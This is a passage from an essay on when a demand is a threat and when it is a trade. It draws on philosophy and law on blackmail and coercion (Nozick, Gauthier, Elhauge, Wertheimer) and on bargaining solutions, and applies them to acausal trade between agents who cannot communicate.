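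Nesov objected that an agent incapable of responding to incentives is not well defined. Such an agent must still do something, and it might hand over $1,000 to everyone who asks. The pay dispute raises the same difficulty. Workers who don't respond to incentives might come to work whatever they are paid, in which case the company has no reason to pay them, or they might never come. The baseline is unpaid work in the first case and no job in the second, but the pay cut is not a threat under either.

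The commenter who suggested this baseline also noticed that if threats count as offers whenever the proposer would have done the harm anyway, agents have an incentive to turn themselves into sadists. The commenter answered that these agents would not have become sadists without expecting others to respond to incentives. So the baseline has to use the values an agent had before it began adapting to its targets. If the first neighbour acquired his taste for loud music after hearing that people on his street pay for quiet, the right comparison is with a quiet evening.

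A case from the discussion of the neighbours is harder for this baseline. One flatmate has been doing all the chores because she always notices the dirt slightly before the other does. She then announces that she will stop unless he does half. If he could not respond to incentives, she would carry on cleaning, so refusal leaves him below the baseline. This baseline therefore classes her demand as a threat, though few people would call it extortion. She might prefer a dirty flat to an unfair one, in which case she would have stopped anyway. Otherwise, the reason for siding with her is that he had no claim to her work, which is a judgement about rights.

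The Nash equilibrium gives the same verdicts on the neighbours and the flatmate without requiring anyone to imagine an unresponsive agent. But it must be an equilibrium in plain actions, such as paying or pressing a button, not in policies for responding to each other. When Alice and Bob choose policies, one of the two equilibria is successful extortion. When they choose plain actions, Alice doesn't press the button because it would cost her $500, and Bob doesn't pay because it would cost him $1,000, so the equilibrium payoffs are (10,000, 10,000).

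Some games have several equilibria even when the players choose only plain actions. When firefighters go on strike, the union and city hall each accuse the other of endangering people. A commenter on Nesov's post compared this to Hawk–Dove. The natural default, in which both sides hold back, is not an equilibrium, because each would gain by pressing harder. In each equilibrium one side yields, and the two sides disagree about which side it should be. The blockade of Cuba created much the same problem.

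Many philosophers prefer a baseline of norms or rights. Robert Nozick's "normal or natural or expected course of events" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In the pay dispute, the first meaning would suggest that last year's wages are the baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. By the same reasoning, the fact that the company paid those wages last year doesn't make them the baseline.

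Alan Wertheimer, whose book is the standard modern work on coercion, takes the second meaning. For him, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate their rights. Whether a proposal is a threat then depends on which rights people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if refusing an easy rescue violates nobody's rights, someone who comes across a drowning person can demand an exorbitant sum for saving them without making a threat.

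There is also a risk of circularity. *Are Markets Coercive?* (Zwolinski, 2026) criticises libertarians who define coercion as a violation of rights and then cite its absence to defend the market. Anyone who doubts that the underlying property rights are just will doubt the conclusion too. Zwolinski thinks that leaving morality out altogether also fails, because too much then counts as coercion. The legal theorist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's right to exclude others. Zwolinski replies that, by that logic, someone who keeps both kidneys coerces a patient who will die without one.

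Wertheimer allows that different questions call for different baselines, and this seems the right way to treat the person who enjoys blowing up cars. A court should ask about rights, and would find a threat. A target deciding whether refusal will protect its car should ask what the proposer would do without any hope of payment. He would blow it up anyway, so a policy of refusing would not save the car, and paying $10,000 may be worthwhile if the car is worth more. The surplus test is meant to guide decisions like the target's, which favours the unresponsive-target baseline, or the Nash equilibrium where there is only one.

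### When no status quo precedes the deal

Agents in separate universes have no earlier wages or treaties to refer to, and no court to decide what they owe each other. Armstrong thinks that for people, settling on some default matters more than finding the right one, since everyone can adjust once they know what it is. Acausal traders cannot agree on a default by talking, so they need one that each can work out alone.

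ECL makes the problem sharper because it involves no actual bargaining. Each participant chooses an action based on its beliefs about the others, so it is unclear what would count as failing to agree. Treutlein takes the Nash equilibrium as the natural baseline. In the ECL model, an agent's payoff is the sum of what all the agents, including itself, produce for it. One agent's action doesn't change how much another's is worth, so each agent has a best way of pursuing its own values whatever the others do. The baseline is the outcome in which they all do this, which is (1, 1) for the two makers.

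This avoids the trouble with Hawk–Dove, where the best action depends on what the other side does. It also matches the unresponsive-target baseline, because an agent that expects no response from distant strangers has no reason to do anything but pursue its own values. The assumption about payoffs does not hold for some agents, such as one that cares about average well-being across the universe, because they cannot add up the contributions in this way.

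### A trade that harms a third party

With more than two agents, Treutlein finds a serious problem with this baseline. In one example, three players each choose among three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 produces | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Player 2 produces | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Player 3 produces | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

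*Value produced for players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.*

Each player does best for itself with option 1. When all three choose it, player 1 gets 5, player 2 gets 5 and player 3 gets 15, so the Nash equilibrium is (5, 5, 15). Of player 3's 15 units, 10 come from the other two players, who happen to benefit it while pursuing their own goals.

Players 1 and 2 also share a goal, which they can pursue by both switching to option 2. Each then gets 4 units from itself and 4 from the other, for a total of 8, while player 3 keeps only the 5 it makes for itself. Each partner gains 3 units from the trade and player 3 loses 10, so if the units are comparable, the trade destroys more value than it creates. It still passes both comparisons of the surplus test when the test is applied only to players 1 and 2.

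If players 1 and 2 choose option 3 while player 3 keeps to option 1, the result is (6, 6, 17), which is better than the equilibrium for all three. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by themselves, so they have no reason to accept 6. Treutlein shows that no outcome can satisfy everyone here. Player 3 can hold out for 15 if it expects the others to go back to their separate goals, but players 1 and 2 can get 8 each only if both choose option 2, which leaves player 3 with at most 5.

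Suppose player 3 had something to offer, and players 1 and 2 adopted a policy of working together without player 3 unless it joined on their terms. Refusing would leave player 3 with 5 instead of 15, which is a threat if the baseline is the Nash equilibrium. But players 1 and 2 would only be doing what is best for themselves, not trying to pressure anyone, and player 3 could not deter them by refusing. "No interaction" here could mean that nobody interacts, or only that nobody interacts with player 3.

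Treutlein suggests a different disagreement point that takes the second meaning. Each player assumes that the others may form any groups they like and settle on any compromise that is efficient for the group, including the one that happens to be worst for the player left out. It does not assume that they will go out of their way to harm it. The player's baseline is the best it can do for itself, plus the least that each of the others might produce for it under such compromises. In symbols, for player *j*,

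*d*(*j*) = max *u*(*j*, *j*) + Σ *A*(*i*, *j*),

where *u*(*i*, *j*) is what player *i*'s action produces for player *j*, the maximum is over *j*'s own actions, and the sum runs over all the other players *i*. The quantity *A*(*i*, *j*) is the smallest value of *u*(*i*, *j*) across every group that includes *i*, even *i* alone, and every Pareto-optimal strategy for that group. A strategy is Pareto-optimal for a group if no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off.

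In the example, player 1 produces 5 for player 3 when acting alone, but 0 when it chooses option 2 with player 2, so *A*(1, 3) is 0. *A*(2, 3) is 0 for the same reason. Each player can count only on the 5 it makes for itself, so the new baseline is (5, 5, 5). Player 3 no longer has a claim to the benefits it received while players 1 and 2 failed to cooperate, and their trade leaves it at the baseline.

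With only two parties, the formula gives the Nash equilibrium again, provided each has a single best way of pursuing its own values. The makers' baseline therefore stays at (1, 1). This condition matters because the formula excludes a harmful action only if it leaves the group taking it worse off. Pressing the button costs Alice $500, so it cannot be her best action alone or part of an efficient compromise with Bob. If pressing it were free, it would tie with not pressing it, and the baseline would include the press because the formula uses the worst case.

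The choice of baseline also changes what the parties would agree to. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In the example, a disagreement point of (5, 5, 15) leads to (6, 6, 17) under this rule. A disagreement point of (5, 5, 5) leads to (7, 7, 11), with players 1 and 2 dividing their efforts equally between options 2 and 3. This second bargain is not stable, since players 1 and 2 can still leave and get 8 each, although Treutlein hoped that the new disagreement point would lead to a stable one. Treutlein proves that stable outcomes do exist in such games. One of them here is (8, 8, 5), which gives player 3 nothing beyond its baseline.

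## How has the same test fared with blackmail and ordinary exchange?

Long before anyone wrote about acausal trade, philosophers and lawyers compared exchanges with what would have happened without the other party. They have argued most about blackmail because it looks so much like an ordinary sale.

### The blackmail puzzle

In *Blackmail* (written in 1979 and published in 1993), Ginsburg and Shechtman imagine a man who photographs a temperance campaigner drinking whiskey. He may legally send the picture to the newspapers or keep it to himself, but he commits a crime if he offers to sell her the negative and says he will otherwise go to the newspapers.

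Suppose exposure would harm the campaigner as much as losing $30,000, and the blackmailer asks for $10,000. Both prefer payment to exposure, just as a buyer and a seller both prefer a sale to no sale. But she would be $10,000 better off if he had never appeared than if she pays.

Hardin points out in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* that some blackmail has the same strategic structure as ordinary exchange, so how the parties rank the outcomes can't show that one is wrong and the other is not. In one of its early uses, "blackmail" meant the tribute that English people near the border gave Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. Chieftains who kept other raiders away were selling a service, while those who only held back their own men were running a protection racket. A farmer might face the same choice in both cases. To tell them apart, he would have to ask how he would fare if the chieftains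 did not exist.

### Nozick's two conditions

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, discusses blackmail while working out when people may forbid one another's risky activities and what compensation they then owe. Someone who buys a good or service benefits from the seller's existence, but someone who pays another person not to harm him gains nothing he wouldn't have had if that person had left him alone. Roughly, Nozick calls an activity productive if it makes buyers "better off than if the seller had nothing at all to do with them".

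An exchange must fail this comparison to be unproductive, but Nozick says failing it is not enough. A neighbour might plan to build an ugly structure on his own land, as he has a right to do. The people next door would be better off if he did not exist, but paying him to drop the plan is still a productive exchange, unless he has no wish to build and made the plan only to be paid for dropping it.

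An unproductive exchange therefore meets two conditions. The absence condition is that the buyer is no better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him. The motive condition is that the seller would have no reason to do the harm if nobody could pay him to refrain. The motive condition is similar to the unresponsive-target baseline, and it also separates the two noisy neighbours.

Nozick supports the motive condition by imagining that such deals are impossible and everyone knows it. If the neighbour never wanted to build, the people next door would lose nothing and keep their money. A blackmailer's victims would also be no worse off. Nozick finds it strange to call an exchange productive if forbidding it would leave one party no worse off.

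### The price of giving up a real plan

Nozick also asks what someone may charge for giving up a plan he really had. In his example, an author's research turns up a secret about someone that would help sell his book. The author may charge that person the royalties he would lose by leaving the secret out, but not the best price he could get. Suppose the secret would add $3,000 to his royalties, and the person would pay up to $10,000 for silence. At $3,000, the author does no better than if he had published the secret, and the person paying him gets the whole surplus of $7,000.

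The surplus test sets no such limit. The author would have published if nobody could pay him not to, so publication is the baseline. Compared with that baseline, any price between $3,000 and $10,000 leaves both of them better off.

Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, objects that Nozick gives no reason for treating the author and the builder differently. Both have real plans, and both leave the buyer worse off than if they did not exist. Yet as Rabinowitz reads Nozick, the builder may charge whatever the buyer will pay, while the author may only cover his losses. Rabinowitz puts both in a new category, "semi-productive exchange", and thinks the limit on the author's price has an outrageous consequence. If the author discovered that a company president had risen through blackmail and fraud, the president could apparently forbid publication by paying him the lost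 royalties.

### Gauthier's proviso

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) uses a similar comparison in a theory of justice as a rational bargain. Gauthier's proviso forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that leaves someone else worse off than that person could have expected to be in their absence. By this measure, pushing a stranger into the water makes him worse off, but walking past him while he drowns does not.

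Gauthier uses the proviso to fix the position from which people bargain. He refuses to start from a threat point, which would let each side gain from the harm it could do. In his parable, masters spend resources on forcing slaves to work. They could free the slaves in return for a promise to keep serving willingly. Both sides would be better off than under continued slavery, because the coercion would stop. But once the masters had given up their means of coercion, the former slaves would have no reason to keep serving.

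Gauthier adds that people willing to keep such bargains would invite others to coerce them before negotiating. This is the incentive argument for refusing threats, applied to the starting point of a negotiation.

### Better off than what?

Libertarian economists in the tradition of Murray Rothbard hold that a just exchange always benefits both parties. They also regard telling a secret as free speech, so they think a blackmailer threatens only what he has a right to do. Wysocki and Dominiak (2023) argue in *How Does Justice Relate to Economic Welfare?* that these views conflict, because if blackmail violates nobody's rights, it is a just exchange that leaves one party worse off.

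*Rejoinder to Wysocki and Dominiak on Blackmail Law and Austrian Economic Welfare* (Block, 2025) quotes their argument at length and answers it. Wysocki and Dominiak distinguish two ways of benefiting. Someone who buys a car benefits relatively, because he prefers the car to his money, and absolutely, because he would be no better off if the dealer disappeared. A highwayman's victim benefits only relatively from handing over his money, and they think the same is true of a blackmailer's target. If a relative benefit were enough, the proposal "your money or your life" would raise welfare.

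Block accepts the distinction, but thinks relative benefit is all that we should require of an exchange. Many harmless deals, he says, fail to benefit people absolutely:

- A man pays his neighbour to shorten a tree that blocks his view.
- A suitor buys his girlfriend's younger brother a film and some food to get him out of the house.
- A customer pays $50 for shoes he values at $60, though he would rather have had them as a gift.

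The shoes do not belong on this list. Without the shopkeeper, the customer would have no shoes from him, so the customer gains $10 absolutely as well as relatively. The tree and the brother are good objections to using absence alone as the baseline, but they do not count against Nozick's motive condition, because the tree grows and the boy stays at home whether or not anyone pays.

Block also argues that the only exchange in blackmail is money for silence, which both sides want. He treats the blackmailer's knowledge of the secret as a fact of life, like the growth of the tree. This fits a gossip who would have talked anyway, but not a blackmailer who went looking for the secret because he expected the target to pay.

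### A blackmailer who means it

Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, examines Nozick's motive condition by imagining a law that stops the blackmailer from making his proposal and changes nothing else. If the blackmailer was bluffing, the target is no worse off under this law, since her secret stays safe and she keeps her money, so paying him is unproductive. If he sincerely meant to tell, he might still do so under this law, and the target would have lost her chance to buy him off. Blackmail backed by a sincere threat can therefore count as productive.

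Wysocki concludes that libertarians should forbid exchanges for being fraudulent, not for being unproductive. A ban on fraud covers the bluffing blackmailer because he gets his money by misrepresenting his intentions. But an exchange can be unproductive without being fraudulent. If a blackmailer sincerely intends to tell the target's friends but is unable to find them, the target pays for nothing, although nobody has deceived her.

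However, a blackmailer can fully intend to reveal a secret if the target refuses to pay, yet have no wish to reveal it if he cannot ask for money. Alice means to press her button if Bob won't pay, but she would not spend $500 to ruin him if he had no way of paying, so she would leave him alone if the law banned such proposals. A sincere threat can therefore meet the motive condition, just as a bluff does. If sincerity counted in a threatener's favour, he could also improve his standing by committing more firmly to doing harm.

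### Contrived threats and uncontrived warnings

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, calls a threat credible if the threatener would carry it out after a refusal, and contrived if he would not have taken the threatened action had he been unable to threaten it. If he would have taken the action anyway, he is giving an "uncontrived warning". Alice's threat is both credible and contrived.

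Making a threat can create reasons to carry it out. Someone who backs down loses face, and perhaps a useful reputation. He may also have prepared for the threat, for instance by taking on debts that make it cheaper for him to break a contract. Elhauge still counts the threat as contrived if the threatener would not have made these preparations without the prospect of using the threat.

Elhauge defends the distinction by comparing what happens when the law deters each kind of proposal. Someone deterred from giving a warning still carries out the action, although both sides would have preferred a deal. Someone deterred from making a contrived threat does not act, and the target is better off. Elhauge therefore keeps morality out of the baseline. If a person will do wrong anyway, forbidding him to warn of it only ensures that the wrong occurs.

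Elhauge also rejects an exception that Nozick allowed in an earlier essay for contrived threats that lead to a deal the target prefers to being left alone. He argues that if the target preferred the deal, the proposer could have obtained it without a threat.

An American case shows how one demand can include both a threat and a warning. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 asked the states to expand Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. A state that declined would lose both the new money for the expansion and its existing Medicaid funds. In 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the condition on the new money but struck down the threat to the existing funds. Elhauge thinks this was right because Congress preferred the existing programme to none, even though it liked the expansion better, and so would have kept paying for the existing programme if it couldn't make the threat. It was never willing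 to provide the new money without the expansion.

Elhauge's distinction separates two harms of blackmail. A contrived threat leaves the target worse off and reveals nothing to anyone. An uncontrived warning, such as one from a reporter who was about to publish, can lead to a deal that benefits both parties but deprives the public of information. If the secret is a crime, Elhauge thinks the public's interest outweighs that of the parties. If it is merely embarrassing, he leaves the answer to other areas of law.

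### Paying to dig up dirt and bury it again

Bob's payment to Alice destroys no value, but only because she already has her button. Ginsburg and Shechtman consider a blackmailer who has not yet found a secret. He expects to spend $200 on research and collect $300 from the target for keeping quiet. If the law allows it, he will go ahead, and $200 worth of effort will have produced nothing. They write that no rational planner would tolerate an industry devoted to "digging up dirt, at real resource cost, and then reburying it".

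Suppose instead that a newspaper would pay him $200 for the story, and the research costs him $180. He would do the work even if the target could never pay. If he has second thoughts about publishing, Ginsburg and Shechtman would let him charge the target up to $200 for his silence. A higher limit would encourage research that is profitable only because targets would pay to suppress the results. Nozick sets the same limit on the author, but this reason for it doesn't depend on fairness between the two parties.

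They apply the same reasoning to a man building a fence that will block his neighbour's view of a mountain. Suppose the first six feet give him privacy, and the view disappears completely at nine. He may ask for money to build lower than six feet, because he would be giving up privacy, but not to stop at six instead of nine, because the extra three feet would only cost him money. If the law allowed the second demand, he might have to build the extra height to show he was serious, then take it down after the neighbour paid.

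The English courts had trouble drawing this line. The Motor Trade Association fixed car prices and put dealers who didn't keep to them on a "stop list", and its members then refused to supply those dealers. In 1926, a jury convicted one of its officials of blackmail for offering to keep a garage off the list for £250. Judges in a later civil case doubted the reasoning behind the conviction, and in 1937 the House of Lords ruled in the association's favour because it was pursuing a legitimate business interest. Elhauge's distinction supports the same result if the association would have listed the garage anyway to protect its prices.

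James Lindgren, a law professor, objected that the argument about waste cannot explain why blackmail is wrong if the blackmailer came across the secret by accident. Ginsburg and Shechtman replied that publishing also takes effort, and that a blackmailer whose target refuses has no reason to make that effort except to gain credibility for future blackmail. The reply is weaker where spreading a secret takes almost no effort, because there is little waste to prevent, although the target still loses her money.

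### Armstrong's photographer

Armstrong tests intuitions about blackmail with a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them. The photographer may have come by them in three ways:

- By chance. The couple happened to be in a shot of other people.
- By design. He hangs around places where lovers meet, hoping for extra money.
- By survival. He has no such plan, but photographers who work elsewhere cannot make a living and have left the trade.

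To compare the criteria, we can assume that the couple would pay up to $1,000 in each case. The chance photographer and the survivor could each sell the shot to a magazine for $200, whether or not the couple were in it, and would if the couple did not pay. The survivor could not stay in business on what magazines pay. The photographer who lurks by design has no other buyer and would delete the picture if he could not ask the couple for money.

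| Criterion | By chance | By design | By survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's two conditions | May charge $200 | Unproductive | May charge $200 |
| Gauthier's proviso | May charge $200 | Forbidden | May charge $200 |
| Wysocki's reading of Nozick | Productive | Productive if he sincerely means to publish | Productive |
| Ginsburg and Shechtman's limit | May charge $200 | Forbidden | May charge $200 |
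| Elhauge's distinction | Warning, with no limit on the price | Contrived threat | Contrived threat |

The entries for Gauthier come from comparing how each side fares with how it would fare if the other were absent. The chance photographer would have $200 from the magazine without the couple, and they would pay nothing without him. Anything he takes from them beyond $200 therefore improves his position by worsening theirs.

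The two criteria treat the survivor differently. He has the same plans as the chance photographer, so Nozick's motive condition gives the same result for both. Ginsburg and Shechtman arrive at a price of $200 without considering his plans, because any higher price would pay photographers to go where the lovers are. He would go out of business at $200, and by their argument nothing of value would be lost.

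Elhauge's distinction depends on what would have happened if photographers could not make such demands. The survivor would have changed jobs, the picture would not exist, and the couple's secret would be safe, so his threat is contrived even though he never schemed to make one. Elhauge reasons similarly about ships that search for wrecks. If the price set by salvage law does not cover the cost of searching, the ships would never have come without the power to ask for more, and the wreck would have stayed on the rocks. Their demand for a higher price is therefore a warning.

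The result of the surplus test depends on whose refusal sets the baseline. If only this couple refuses, the survivor sells the shot to the magazine, and compared with that outcome his offer is a trade. If couples in general refused, he would be in another line of work, and compared with that outcome his offer is extortion. A couple should use the first baseline if its decision has no bearing on what other couples do. The second becomes more relevant the more closely couples' decisions are linked.

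### Where the test needs motives or rights

Comparing outcomes is enough if the harm would plainly be pointless without the prospect of payment. Nozick, Gauthier, Ginsburg and Shechtman, and Elhauge all have grounds to reject the sham building plan and the secret that someone dug up to sell back.

The comparison is harder if the threatener might have wanted to do the harm anyway. Nozick thinks a writer who delights in revealing secrets may charge differently from one who does not. Ginsburg and Shechtman admit that a man who values spite might really want the extra three feet of fence. They think the law should ignore this, because reliable evidence of his state of mind is expensive and perhaps unobtainable. Elhauge's distinction strictly requires a finding only about what the threatener would have done, but his motive is often the best evidence of that.

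Knowing the motive may not settle who is entitled to what. In one of Rabinowitz's examples, Otto tells his racist neighbour Archie that he will sell his house to a black family. Otto's only reason is to get Archie to pay him not to sell, so the proposal meets both of Nozick's conditions, and Nozick's principle would allow Archie to forbid the sale. Rabinowitz doubts that Nozick would want this result. The surplus test also classes the proposal as extortion, which gives Archie a reason not to pay, but it doesn't determine whether he has a right to stop the sale.

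Rights can also determine the baseline. In 1849, three whaling ships found another stranded on rocks in the Arctic just before winter and bought its oil for very little. They later argued that the stranded ship was better off than if they had left the oil behind. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. Elhauge explains that salvage law set a price at which taking the oil was highly profitable, so the three ships would have taken it at that price if they could not have held out for better terms. The right comparison was therefore a sale at the legal price, not an abandoned cargo.

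Many bargains have no such baseline price. Suppose a shop is worth $1,500 a month to its present tenant, and the landlord could get $1,000 from anyone else. Any rent above $1,000 seems to rest on a contrived threat by the landlord, because he would accept $1,000 if he could not insist on more. But any rent below $1,500 seems to rest on a contrived threat by the tenant, because she would pay $1,500 if she could not insist on less. Elhauge concedes that his test is "not helpful" here. He would enforce whatever rent they agree on, because any rent in this range leaves both of them better off than dealing with someone else.

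## Is a demand for most of the surplus a threat?

The landlord and the tenant both want a deal and disagree only about the rent. The two makers can likewise disagree only about how to split the surplus. In the lopsided deal, the target got 2 units when an equal exchange would have given it 10, but the proposal still passed both comparisons.

### Every split above the baseline passes

Suppose the target works full time for the proposer, while the proposer spends a fraction *q* of its effort on itself and the rest on the target. The proposer gets 10 + *q* units, and the target gets 10(1 − *q*). Each has a baseline of 1 unit, so the proposer always gains, and the target gains if *q* is below 0.9. Refusal again returns both to the baseline, which makes every demand with *q* below 0.9 a trade.

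| Share of effort the proposer keeps (*q*) | Proposer | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal exchange) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 0.85 | 10.85 | 1.5 | 12.35 |
| 0.89 | 10.89 | 1.1 | 11.99 |
| No interaction | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At *q* = 0.85, the proposer gains 0.85 units over the equal exchange and the target loses 8.5. If the units are comparable, the demand wastes 7.65 of the 18 units of surplus the two could have created. The demand still counts as creating surplus because the test compares the outcome with no interaction, not with the best available deal.

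A target that considers this offer alone should take it, since 1.5 is more than 1. Whether it should be known to take such offers depends on how proposers respond to a refusal. Suppose a fraction *g* of them would fall back on the equal exchange and the rest would walk away. A refuser then averages 1 + 9*g*, which beats 1.5 if *g* is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. Refusing this offer forfeits only the extra half unit, whereas Bob lost $9,000 by refusing. Alice could increase the loss from refusing by threatening something worse, but a hard bargainer can increase it only by offering more.

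### Negotiation, extortion or neither

Opinions differ on whether a demand for most of the surplus is a threat. One participant in an online argument about acausal blackmail defined a threatener as someone who would do worse than its own best alternative in order to influence the target. The participant considered dividing the gains from trade a separate problem, in which negotiation and extortion are equivalent. Either side can block a deal that both want, and you can't tell from the payoffs which side's demand is unreasonable.

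In Armstrong's 2016 account, a demand for most of the surplus differs from a threat because a negotiator who walks away only returns the other party to the default. A commenter on that account argued that wishing a trading partner had not committed in advance is no sign of extortion, since everyone would prefer a partner with no fixed minimum. The commenter would rather partners not commit to taking 90% of the gains, but would also rather they not commit to taking 10%.

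The third view fits the surplus test best. A demand for 90% of the surplus can be a trade and still be worth refusing, just as a shopper can turn down a price without considering it a threat.

### Wrecking a deal in front of others

Armstrong later argued in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* (Armstrong, 2020) that extortion and hard bargaining affect onlookers differently. In the paper, an extorter demands something and will hurt the target if refused, even if he also hurts himself. Brinkmanship is hard bargaining by someone who will wreck the deal unless he likes the terms, even if he also loses by it. Both have to show that they would follow through.

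Suppose Alice has a button for each of twenty people in Bob's position. If one refuses and she presses his button, she loses $500 but shows the other nineteen that she follows through. If they then each pay the full $1,000, she comes out $18,500 ahead, which is more than the $18,000 she would get if all twenty paid $900. An extorter may therefore want somebody to resist. Firmly refusing on principle doesn't protect a person, because ruining him still shows the others what happens if they refuse.

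A reputation for wrecking deals is much less useful. The other nineteen potential partners see that the hard bargainer may walk out on them too, so they make fewer and worse offers. The hard bargainer also gains nothing by persisting after a deal has failed, so a partner can believably commit to rejecting unfair terms.

The argument depends on how many agents there are on each side:

| Proposers and targets | Armstrong's example | Extortion | Brinkmanship |
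|---|---|---|---|
| One and one | The superpowers in the Cold War | No clear default and no best behaviour | Essentially the same as extortion |
| One and many | A mafia selling "protection" | Effective and hard to resist | Ineffective |
| Many and one | A government that won't negotiate with terrorists | The target gains by resisting, and the extorters have nobody to impress | Even less effective, since the target can hold out for good terms from some and so put pressure on the rest |
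| Many and many | None | Hard to predict, with several fairly stable outcomes, as in Hawk–Dove | Ineffective |

The last column rests on three generous assumptions: nobody can force anybody else into a deal, everyone has roughly the same idea of a fair one, and everyone gains about as much from each fair deal. Armstrong concedes that if ideas of fairness vary, some brinkmanship will benefit those who use it, as long as onlookers don't find it excessive, but expects a rough consensus to emerge as an average of everyone's judgements.

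A commenter objected that Walmart had done very well by buying only from suppliers with cut-rate prices. Armstrong answered that this is closer to extortion, because refusing to buy from a small supplier with only one possible buyer amounts to ruining it. In an example from the discussion, it costs Walmart $1 to investigate a supplier, and no supplier will sell for less than $10. One offers $10.50. Walmart publicly refuses and spends at least $11 to investigate and buy from another. It loses at least 50 cents but builds a reputation, which is useful because suppliers have to deal with Walmart.

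The surplus test leads to a different verdict, because a supplier that Walmart turns away is no worse off than if Walmart did not exist. Armstrong's contrast depends on whether the other party can do without the proposer, which is separate from whether refusal leaves that party below the baseline.

### When nobody can watch

Armstrong's argument about extortion explicitly sets acausal situations aside. In separate universes, nobody sees Alice press a button or a maker walk away, so neither can earn a reputation by doing it. Taken literally, this puts every encounter in the first row of the table, where extortion and brinkmanship are the same.

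Prediction partly replaces an audience. If a maker insists on *q* = 0.85, partners who can predict this and have a choice will work for someone less greedy, so the case against hard bargaining still holds where other partners are available. But an extorter's punishment of one target no longer works as a public demonstration if the other targets have already worked out the extorter's policy. The policy itself might still benefit the extorter, depending, as before, on how many targets give in.

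An audience may not help an extorter. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists fear, respect and credibility among the benefits of carrying out a threat, and the loss of future trade with the victim and less cooperation from everyone else among the drawbacks. Baumann expects, without much confidence, that the overall effect is usually bad for the threatener.

Agents that reason similarly have a different reason to moderate their demands. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* applies this idea to a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Adam has $100 to divide with Becky. He could commit to offering her one cent, but then he should expect that Becky, reasoning the same way, has committed to rejecting anything below $99.99. If both commit to an even split instead, each gets $50 without communicating. One reader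 replied that Adam might be a simple program that always offers 5%. Becky's reasoning can't influence such a program, so she should take the $5.

If the two sides do not reason alike, they can still commit to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of AI systems that do this by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Parties who can't talk also need a way to divide the surplus. The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains.

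Take the no-interaction outcome as the disagreement point. In the makers' deals the proposer gains 9 + *q* and the target gains 9 − 10*q*, so the product is

(9 + *q*)(9 − 10*q*).

The product of the two parties' gains is 81 for the equal exchange, 4.9 at *q* = 0.85 and zero at *q* = 0.9. Deals that favour the target by the same amounts give the same products, so the equal exchange has the largest product and is the Nash bargaining solution. Similarly, if two people who value money alike divide $10, the product is largest when each gets $5.

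Multiplying the gains avoids having to compare what a paperclip is worth to one maker with what a staple is worth to the other, for which there is no common unit. If the target counts its payoffs in tens or in thousandths, every product changes by the same factor, so the same outcome still has the largest product. If the rule maximised the sum instead, the answer would depend on the choice of unit.

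*Gains from trade* (Armstrong, 2013) objects that the product of the parties' gains, which the Nash bargaining solution maximizes, "makes no intrinsic sense at all". It also objects that the solution ignores power, because the solution would stay the same even if one party controlled nothing. An alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of what it would gain if it had complete control of the other.

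The two rules agree about the makers, but they can give different results. Suppose the target, working full time, can make only 4 units of the proposer's good instead of 10. Under the Nash solution, each still works full time for the other, so the proposer gets 4 and the target gets 10. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the proposer keeps 12% of its effort for itself, so the proposer gets 4.12 and the target gets 8.8. Each then gets 78% of the most it could gain.

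Armstrong proposed a third rule, which sets that maximum gain to 1 for each party and then maximises the sum of their gains. It can leave one party below the default, so some of its deals would fail the surplus test. Armstrong accepted this because a party unsure whom it will meet can expect to gain more from such deals than it loses. A commenter pointed out that if both parties value resources in proportion to the amount, the one that contributes slightly more ends up with everything.

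Both (4, 10) and (4.12, 8.8) pass the surplus test. Makers who sincerely follow different rules would each find the other's proposal a little unfair. If both refused on principle, they would be left with 1 unit each.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to resist exploitation without losing every deal over a small disagreement. An early version appears in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), where two agents who can read each other's source code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 8 if both always defect and 12 if both always cooperate. One player might offer to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided the other always cooperates. The first player would then get 14 and the second 9. Both would do better than under mutual defection, but Yudkowsky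 thinks a rational agent should obviously refuse, because otherwise nobody would offer it anything better.

However, he would accept 10 for himself and 11 for an opponent who sincerely believes that the fair result is 11 for him and 13 for the opponent. The opponent would get 12 from the deal he considers fair, so it gains nothing by holding, or pretending to hold, a more self-serving view.

In a later version, from Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016), the responder accepts any offer of at least the fair share, and accepts a lower one with a probability just small enough to make it unprofitable for the proposer. If the sum is $10 and the fair share is $5, the responder accepts a demand for *x* dollars, when *x* is above $5, with a probability slightly below 5/*x*. A demand for $6 succeeds slightly less than 5/6 of the time and a demand for $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time, so the proposer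 expects a little under $5 either way. Rejecting every demand above $5 would also deter greed, but then two people who differed by a cent about the fair share would get nothing.

Yudkowsky compares the rule with how people behave in one experiment:

| Proposer keeps | Responder gets | Acceptance under the rule | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
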